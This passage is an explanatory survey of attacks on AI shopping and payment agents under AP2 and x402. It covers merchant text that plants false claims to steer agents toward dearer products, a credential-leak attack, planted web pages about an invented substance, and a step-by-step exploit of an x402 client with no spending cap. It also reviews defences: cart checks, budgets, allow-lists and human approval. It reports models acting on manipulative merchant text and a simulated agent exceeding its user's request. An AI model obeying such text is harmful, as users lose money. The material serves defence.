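Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). It uses ordinary code to compare each step of a purchase with what the user authorised, so it doesn't depend mainly on recognising suspicious text. It has three main parts.

With session-bound credentials, the agent now sends the credential provider the current session's identifier instead of an email address, and the provider looks up which customer logged in. The provider returns a short-lived token that works once, for one cart and one merchant. A merchant's text can't substitute another customer's email address because the request has no field for one.

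The provider could also stop this leak with a simpler rule, refusing any lookup for an account that doesn't belong to the current session. Louck and colleagues acknowledge this, but their design also stops a thief from using a stolen token with a different merchant or cart.

**Matching the cart to the listing.** When the merchant displays its products, the agent's code records each product's identifier, price and currency. Before accepting a signed cart, the code checks that every item and price matches this record, and that the quantities don't exceed the user's request. It also checks the arithmetic. For items with prices *p*<sub>i</sub> and quantities *q*<sub>i</sub>, and separately listed charges *c*<sub>j</sub> such as tax and shipping, the total must be

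Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>*q*<sub>i</sub> + Σ *c*<sub>j</sub>.

The payee must be the merchant that displayed the product, so the mandate doesn't have to name the payee in advance. This is useful when the user doesn't know which shop the agent will choose.

**Confirmation of extra spending.** If the user has not set a budget, the code finds the cheapest product that meets the request. The user must then confirm any cart that contains a more expensive product. In the shoe example, the user would have to approve spending $140 when a suitable pair was listed at $90.

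A-VIP also scans merchant text for suspicious commands, but only as a secondary check, which is sensible given the scanner's errors. It wrongly rejected 12 per cent of 50 harmless texts chosen to be difficult. When language models rewrote attacks to get past it, 79 per cent of the cart commands and 17 per cent of the credential commands succeeded.

The other checks don't depend on wording, so rewording a command doesn't help an attacker get past them. They also make no extra calls to a language model. The researchers estimate that the whole defence adds about 20 milliseconds of computing time to a typical purchase.

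### What AP2's limits and the new checks stopped

AP2 can limit payees and amounts, but only if a developer sets those limits. The sample agent in the main experiments leaves them empty, and AP2's code treats an empty list as having no violations. Google's other sample agent, for purchases made while the user is away, sets both limits.

Louck and colleagues ran AP2's checking code on the results of attacks that used false facts, to see what these limits would have stopped. In these attacks, merchants made false claims about the transaction as well as the products, for example that an extra item could not be sold separately. Nearly all of the 27 models produced carts that reflected such claims, and only Claude Opus 5 pointed them out to the user.

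| Result of the attack | Cases | Effect of AP2's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to another payee | 634 | The payee list rejects all 634 |
| Price rises from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A $349 ceiling rejects all 534 |
| Cart contains an unrequested extra | 597 | The ceiling accepts all 597 |
| Agent picks a dearer product | 567 | A tight ceiling rejects all 567, but a generous one accepts them |

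The payee list is the strongest result because it stopped every redirected payment, however the merchant justified it. The price ceiling worked because the researchers set it at exactly the displayed price, and a user who had allowed $450 would have paid the extra $52.35.

The ceiling did not block the bundled extras because they did not raise the total. A-VIP's comparison with the listing would catch them, since the merchant had never displayed the extra items.

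*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), a companion paper by Louck, describes 14 flaws in AP2 version 0.2 that don't depend on misleading a model. It also points out that the specification doesn't enforce payee limits, so a developer can follow it and still have no protection against redirected payments.

The cart checks did not stop Selection Whisper. Louck and colleagues ran them on 68 carts in which a false claim had led the agent to a more expensive product, and all 68 passed. Each cart named a displayed product at its displayed price, so the code had nothing to reject.

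The confirmation rule flagged all 68. It was bound to, because it flags anything more expensive than the cheapest match, and the merchant in every one of these attacks was promoting a more expensive product. The rule also flagged 16 of 24 legitimate purchases in which the more expensive product was the right choice. The requests for those 16 gave no budget, while the requests for the other eight did.

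For requests without a budget, the rule therefore flagged every attack and every legitimate premium purchase. Users who see a prompt learn that a cheaper match exists, which is useful, but they can't tell from it whether the merchant lied. If they ask why the agent chose the more expensive shoes, the agent may well repeat the false claim that the others are unavailable. Louck and colleagues accept that the rule won't help users who approve prompts without reading them.

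They also say that a stated budget removes the extra prompts without reducing protection, but this doesn't follow from their rule. If the user allows $150, the agent can buy the $140 shoes without asking, whether the user wanted them or the merchant misled the agent. The budget caps the loss, but the user no longer gets the prompt that would have revealed the substitution.

The rule also misses false claims that promote the cheapest product. A merchant could use one to sell a poor $85 pair of shoes to a user who would have preferred the better $90 pair.

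### Google's response

Louck and colleagues reported the credential attack to Google's vulnerability reward programme. Google accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the fix depended on solving another problem in software that AP2 relies on. When the researchers published their results, the attack still worked on the current sample code.

They reported the false-fact attacks separately, and Google was still reviewing them. A fix would be harder to define because no step in AP2 malfunctions when an agent accepts a merchant's false claim.

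Another team, Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera, also attacked AP2's sample code through product descriptions. *Poisoned Mandates*, their poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, describes putting text in a single description field and following it through the whole purchase. They built five attacks this way, and needed only a registered merchant with an ordinary shop. Like Louck and colleagues, they criticize the protocol for not treating the merchant's description as text an attacker controls.

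### False claims and ordinary sales talk

A false claim that a product has been discontinued is clearly dishonest. But one of the most successful sentences in the consumer test said that the more expensive item was at least as good on every specification. Shop assistants often make this kind of claim, and it is sometimes true. A definition of attack that included every sentence favouring a more expensive product would also include most advertising.

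Ordinary sales lines can also have a large effect on agents. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this in money. They showed a model two products matched on price and quality, added a sales line to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of runs in which the model picks the product when it costs *g* per cent more than the other, the value of the sales line is

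the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½.

They tested headphones and coffee machines. The values below are for headphones.

| Sales line | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few are left in stock | 1.6% | 0% |
| A best-seller, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% |

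With GPT-4o, the best-seller line was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. In the last line of the table, both versions state the same fact, so the seller gained a large advantage without adding any information, true or false. Claude Sonnet's lower values partly reflect a stronger reaction to price, since it also preferred the expert-recommended product when the prices were equal. These models are older than most that Louck and colleagues tested, so the exact values are of limited use now.

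Buecheler and colleagues distinguish persuasion from deception by whether it is truthful. This distinction is clear in principle, and it would count the false claim about the discontinued shoes as deception. But an agent often can't check whether a claim is true, and a merchant can mislead the agent without writing anything false in the listing.

Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, showed how such an attack could work.

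1. The merchant invents a substance, "blizyester", and writes in its listing that the product doesn't contain any. This is true, because blizyester doesn't exist.
2. The agent has never heard of blizyester and searches the web for it.
3. The only results are pages that the merchant has planted, which link blizyester to serious harm.
4. The agent tries to protect the user by ranking the merchant's product above competitors that don't carry the same assurance.

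The researchers tested this on lists of seven beauty products, food supplements, jobs or rental homes. In most categories, the planted information led Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rank the merchant's item higher. GPT-5.4 largely ignored it. The researchers simulated the search results instead of publishing false pages, so they didn't test whether such pages would appear in a search.

Claude Opus 4.8 was among the exposed models, which complicates the good results for Claude Opus 5. The models and attacks were different, but checking an unfamiliar claim helps only if the agent finds a reliable source. In this attack, the agent finds the false information because it decides to check.

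When the researchers asked directly, most models identified the invented substances and the planted text as fake almost every time. While ranking products, however, Opus 4.8 mentioned manipulation in at most 10 per cent of its explanations, and in one case it called the text fabricated and still promoted the item. Telling agents to distrust every unfamiliar term would not work, because models were poor at distinguishing invented terms from real ones that had appeared since February 2026.

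Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that text is an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. This definition works well for the disputed refund, because a buyer has no authority to set the shop's refund policy. A web page that names a new payee for someone else's invoice would also count as an attack.

A merchant's own listing is harder to classify this way. The merchant has the authority to say what it has in stock, but not to decide which shoes the user should buy. Every advertisement tries to influence that decision, so a strict reading would make all advertising an attack. A narrower reading would allow claims about the merchant's own goods, but it would again depend on whether those claims are true.

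Platform rules have a similar gap. Davidson and colleagues surveyed 15 platforms and found that all require sellers to be truthful about their own products, but none has rules to protect AI agents that read what sellers write. They recommend banning content designed to steer or hijack an agent. They would enforce the ban through spot checks, because testing what every listing leads an agent to search for would cost too much.

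Such a rule would still leave hard cases. Buecheler and colleagues compared nine sales lines on GPT-4o and picked the one with the largest effect. When they tested it again, its effect was 13.3 percentage points larger than the average of the nine. A merchant could do the same with nine true statements. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that content tuned to how an agent weighs legitimate evidence is hard to classify.

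## October 2026: a missing spending limit and what limits can stop

A price ceiling blocked every raised price in Louck and colleagues' tests, but on 22 October 2026 the security company V12 disclosed that the standard x402 client had shipped without one. Developers add x402 payments to their programs with software kits called SDKs. According to The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw* (2026), an agent using these SDKs could sign a payment for its wallet's entire balance of a supported token if a hostile server requested it.

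### How a server could ask for everything

The default client took the first offer in a server's quote and did not limit the amount. A hostile service in the weather example could have exploited this as follows.

1. The agent buys a one-cent forecast. The payment shows the service the address of the agent's wallet.
2. The service looks up the wallet's balance on the public blockchain and finds $495 in USDC.
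3. The next time the agent asks for a forecast, the service puts an offer for 495,000,000 units, or $495, at the top of its quote.
4. The client takes that offer and signs it.
5. The service submits the signed payment and collects the money.

This worked only if the program signed payments automatically, the developer had set no limit, and the token supported transfers by signature, as USDC does.

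None of these steps requires the service to mislead a model. But the agent first has to choose the hostile service, and a misleading listing could make that more likely, as it did in Li and colleagues' simulated directory.

V12 found the flaw by reviewing the code and running local tests. Neither V12 nor the x402 Foundation, which maintains the SDKs, has publicly reported an attack that used it.

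The missing limit was one of 25 flaws that V12 found. Antipov (2026) reports in *Отдали криптокошельки роботам?* that V12 rated three as critical, 13 as high severity and nine as medium or low. Another critical flaw let buyers on Solana obtain goods without paying, because the facilitator's code accepted a token approval as payment. An approval permits a later transfer but moves no money. The third critical flaw was that the client signed login messages without checking that the domain in the message matched the site it was visiting, so a hostile site could obtain a signature meant for a different one. V12 obtained such a signature but did not take over a real account.

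### The fix and the missing warning

V12 reported the critical and high-severity flaws on 12 August, and the foundation released fixes for the three critical ones on 18 August. By default, the new clients refuse any payment above $1. They also accept only the dollar stablecoins they recognise, such as USDC. A stablecoin is a token designed to keep a steady value. The token rule is necessary because a client can't apply a dollar limit to a token of unknown value.

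Existing programs get these limits only when their developers upgrade, and many developers may not know they should. The foundation published no security advisory, and its release notes list the fixes without calling them security fixes. On 23 October, The Hacker News checked the usual public lists of known flaws and found no warnings about the last unprotected TypeScript and Python versions.

GitLab's *x402 SDK Security Advisory* (2026) shows that the project had already issued an advisory in March, for a flaw that affected servers accepting payments on Solana. That advisory said users' funds were not at risk. The case for an advisory was stronger for the missing limit, which did put users' funds at risk.

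### 500 payments of 99 cents

The new cap applies to each payment separately. If a service charges $0.99 five hundred times, every payment passes, and the total is

500 × $0.99 = $495.

The attacker can no longer take the money in one payment, so they have to get the agent to pay repeatedly. A dishonest seller could do this by splitting a data set into 500 pages and charging for each one. At one payment every two seconds, the agent would pay for all of them in under 17 minutes. Some agents would stop earlier, since some models in Chen, Hsieh and Fu's tests refused repeat charges.

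The new defaults do not include a cumulative limit. PyPI's *x402 Python SDK*, the documentation for a version released in November, describes a cap on each payment and a list of allowed tokens, but no limit on total spending. Antipov also says developers have to set an overall budget themselves. They can do this with a function that runs before each payment and can cancel it.

Developers can also weaken the defaults. One setting turns off all the spending controls, and the documentation describes doing so as useful for tests and for programs where a person confirms each payment. If a developer allows every token, the $1 cap still covers the recognised dollar stablecoins, but other tokens have no cap. The client still takes the first offer that passes its checks, so if a seller lists a 99-cent offer before a one-cent offer for the same item, the client pays 99 cents unless the developer has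 configured it to choose differently.

The agent wallets Cloudflare announced in August have a similar gap. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that their controls limit individual payments but leave limits on sequences of payments to the application.

By default, Circle, the company that issues USDC, limits an agent's wallet to a total of 100 USDC a month on any blockchain for which the user has set no limit, according to its *custom policies*. With this limit, the seller of the 500 pages could collect 101 payments, totaling $99.99, before the wallet blocked further payments.

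### What each limit checks

A per-payment cap compares the amount in a quote with a fixed maximum. In Coinbase's *SpendControls*, a cap set for one token does not apply to payments in other tokens, and a cap set for no particular token compares the raw number of units, ignoring how many decimals each token has. Coinbase's example caps payments in USDC and restricts the blockchain but leaves out the list of allowed tokens, so a payment in another token would bypass the cap unless another setting blocked it.

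A token allow-list closes this gap by refusing every token the developer has not approved. It doesn't limit how much the agent spends in an approved token.

A cumulative budget adds up payments over a period, and it must include payments that are still in progress. Suppose the budget has $1 left and the agent starts ten 99-cent payments at the same moment. If the program counts only completed payments, it will allow all ten. Coinbase's *Configure Your x402 Client* describes a better method, in which the client reserves the money before paying and releases it only if the payment fails. If the outcome is unclear, the money stays reserved, so a mistake leads the agent to spend too little instead of too much. Coinbase offers these controls in its TypeScript kit but not in its Python one.

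Some payments authorise a maximum instead of an exact sum. In x402's "upto" scheme, the client signs for the most that the seller may take, and the facilitator sets the actual charge at settlement. A safe budget would count the full maximum until settlement. Circle similarly counts each token approval at its full amount when the agent submits it.

How much a budget can stop also depends on how it resets. Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026), which covers spending on AI models, describes fixed and sliding periods. If a $10 daily budget resets at midnight, a seller could take $10 just before midnight and another $10 just after. A sliding budget counts spending over the previous 24 hours, so it would block the second $10. Base's *call a paid service* demonstrates a cap for each session, which has the same weakness as the fixed period if the agent can start a new session at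 any time.

A rate limit restricts the number of payments, whatever their size. With a $1 cap on each payment and a limit of ten payments an hour, an agent can lose at most $10 an hour, or $240 a day. But the limit would delay an agent with a legitimate need for 500 forecasts at one cent each, which cost only $5. A budget suits that agent better, although a rate limit gives the user more time to notice a problem.

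A payee allow-list can contain wallet addresses or website names, which protect against different attacks. Fireblocks lets a developer list the websites an agent may pay, and recommends this when a language model can supply the web address. A list of websites can stop the agent from visiting a dishonest shop, but it would take a list of wallet addresses to protect against a proxy that replaces an honest shop's wallet address.

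Restricted wallet keys move the limits out of the agent's program and into the wallet. The owner authorises a second key for the agent, and that key can sign only certain payments. MPP is another protocol for payments by agents, and its *managing agent spend* describes keys with spending limits, approved recipients and an expiry date. MetaMask's *recurring payments* describes a weekly permission that an agent can use with several sellers until it reaches the cap. Even an attacker who takes over the agent's computer can't use such a key to exceed the limits.

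Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* describes a similar separation. The company's agent program has no spending limit of its own, and Fireblocks applies the limits when the program asks it to sign. Fireblocks also advises keeping little money in the agent's wallet. A balance of *W* adds a third term to the loss formula for AP2 mandates, where *n* is the number of payments, *C* the cap on each and *B* the budget:

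min(*nC*, *B*, *W*).

With $20 in the wallet, the seller of the 500 pages could collect only 20 payments of 99 cents. This protection disappears if a program refills the wallet whenever it runs low, so Fireblocks recommends refilling on a schedule and limiting spending per hour or day.

Whatever limits a developer chooses, the agent must not be able to change its own limits or approve its own payments.

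| Limit | Higher amount | Changed payee | Many small payments | Wrong item at a fair price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-payment cap | Stops amounts above the cap | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Cumulative budget | Caps the total loss | Caps the total loss | Stops them once the budget runs out | Caps the total loss |
| Payee allow-list | No effect if the seller is listed | Stops payment to unlisted payees | No effect if the seller is listed | No effect if the seller is listed |
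| Token allow-list | Stops a switch to an unapproved token | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Rate limit | No effect | No effect | Slows them down | No effect |
| Restricted wallet key | Stops amounts above the key's limit | Stops it if the key restricts recipients | Stops them at the key's total limit or expiry date | Caps the total loss if the key has a total limit |

The limits in the table check amounts, tokens, recipients and timing, so none of them prevents the agent from buying the wrong item at a fair price. Card companies offer a rough check on the type of purchase. Mastercard's *Release Notes July 2026* (2026) describes rules that restrict a card token, a substitute for the card number, to certain merchants, merchant categories or places. An agent with a card token for shoe shops couldn't spend the money at a casino, but it could still buy the wrong shoes.

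### Allow-lists and unknown sellers

A payee allow-list works well for a company that buys from the same five data suppliers every day. But if an agent has to find the cheapest forecast among services the user has never heard of, the list would block the first purchase from every new seller, including honest ones.

The user could approve each new seller before the first purchase, but for a one-cent forecast the check would cost more than the item.

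The developer could instead let the agent spend up to five cents with any unlisted seller and allow larger payments only to sellers on the list. A dishonest seller could get around this limit by registering under many names. With 200 names, it could collect $10. The developer would also need a daily budget for all unlisted sellers together, perhaps 50 cents. The user could still lose 50 cents every day, but might accept that in order to try new services.

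Sellers shouldn't earn a place on the list just by completing a few purchases. A patient attacker could deliver accurate forecasts for a week, then raise the price once the agent had a larger allowance. A cap based on the item's usual price would help, because even a trusted seller would have no reason to charge $5 for a one-cent forecast.

Some allow-lists also permit more than they seem to. Fireblocks gives the example of a list that includes a facilitator's settlement contract, a program on the blockchain that handles payments. If many sellers receive their money through the same contract, approving its address does not distinguish between them.

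### Asking a person

A person can compare a purchase with what they wanted, which none of the limits in the table can do. If the user signs each payment, as with the tool in Base's *x402 payments*, someone who asked for tomorrow's forecast would probably reject a ten-year weather archive, even at a fair price. They would also notice a $40 charge for the forecast.

But a user who sees only the final payment can't tell whether the cheaper shoes are really unavailable. To help the user check, the program would have to show the alternatives it found, ideally using the shop's stock records instead of the agent's explanation.

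Confirming all 500 payments would also take the user about 83 minutes, at ten seconds each. Fireblocks lets companies require approval only above a certain amount, which saves time but doesn't help if the threshold is $1 and every payment is 99 cents. A developer could instead ask the user each time total spending rises by $10. The user would then see 49 prompts for the $495, and could stop the payments at the first one. Coinbase's controls can run a function as spending approaches the limit, which a developer could use to alert the user.

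People also approve things they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Yan compared three arrangements.

- Some participants approved or rejected every action.
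- For others, a language model reviewed the actions automatically.
- The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

Participants who set rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points fewer unwanted actions than those who reviewed everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points fewer than the language model (3.2 to 25.8). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through under this arrangement, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

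At four rules each, 140 rules means 35 participants, who faced 245 unwanted actions in total. They blocked roughly 40 per cent of those actions and let about 60 per cent through. The people who reviewed every action did better by 20.1 points, which suggests that they blocked about 60 per cent and still let about 40 per cent through, so human approval was an unreliable check even in the better arrangement.

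In Yan's study, participants who reviewed every action saw 18 prompts and blocked more than those who had set rules, who saw 10.9 on average. The arrangements differed in several ways, so the study can't show that the extra prompts helped. Security researchers often warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start to accept them without reading. Yan's results don't show this directly, but one session with 18 prompts is weak evidence about how someone would behave after seeing hundreds of payment requests in a month.

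The study also differs from a payment attack because the simulated agent exceeded its instructions without any merchant text misleading it, and many of its actions did not involve money. A seller who tries to make a purchase look reasonable might get more approvals than Yan measured.

For payments, "never" could be a more useful answer than "ask" when users already know what they don't want. If they ruled out any single purchase above $50, they wouldn't have to judge a merchant's explanation for an $80 one. The study suggests that few people set such rules unless a product encourages them to.

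### Getting the money back

Card payments give a buyer more options when these checks fail. Four Pillars' *centralized responsibility is all x402 needs* explains that the bank that issued the card reserves money or credit when it authorises a payment, and the merchant collects it in a separate step. If something goes wrong, the bank can reverse the authorisation, or the buyer can dispute the charge and seek a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant. Card companies can also penalise merchants.

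x402 has no issuer behind the payment. If a server delivers the goods before settlement and settlement then fails, the seller bears the loss. Once settlement succeeds, the buyer bears the risk. A buyer who receives last week's weather can ask the seller for a refund, but a dishonest seller has no reason to give one.

The fake software licence that Zscaler found could be bought by card or with cryptocurrency. A victim who paid the $3 by card could dispute the charge, while one who sent cryptocurrency would have to ask the scammer for a refund. Many card users might not bother to dispute $3, which limits how much chargebacks protect against small thefts.

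A buyer also has a stronger case for a chargeback if nothing arrives than if the agent buys a real $140 pair of shoes because of a false claim about the $90 pair. In the second case, the merchant delivered what the cart listed at the agreed price and can show that the payment was authorised. The buyer would need evidence of the false claim, so a shopping agent should save the product descriptions it relied on.

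When software carries out a payment, the legal principal is still a person or institution, not the software, according to Gong's *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026). But several companies may have contributed to a bad payment, including the model's developer, the wallet provider and the operator of a tool. Gong says that rules for such payments must settle how liability is divided, among other matters. Until they do, a user who loses money through a misled agent may find that each company blames another.

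*x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026) proposes a refund claim that can follow a settled x402 payment. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit for discussion as a possible internet standard, and is not part of x402 itself. A standard claim would make it easier for software to request a refund and record the answer, but the original transfer would remain final, so the seller or someone else would still have to agree to pay.
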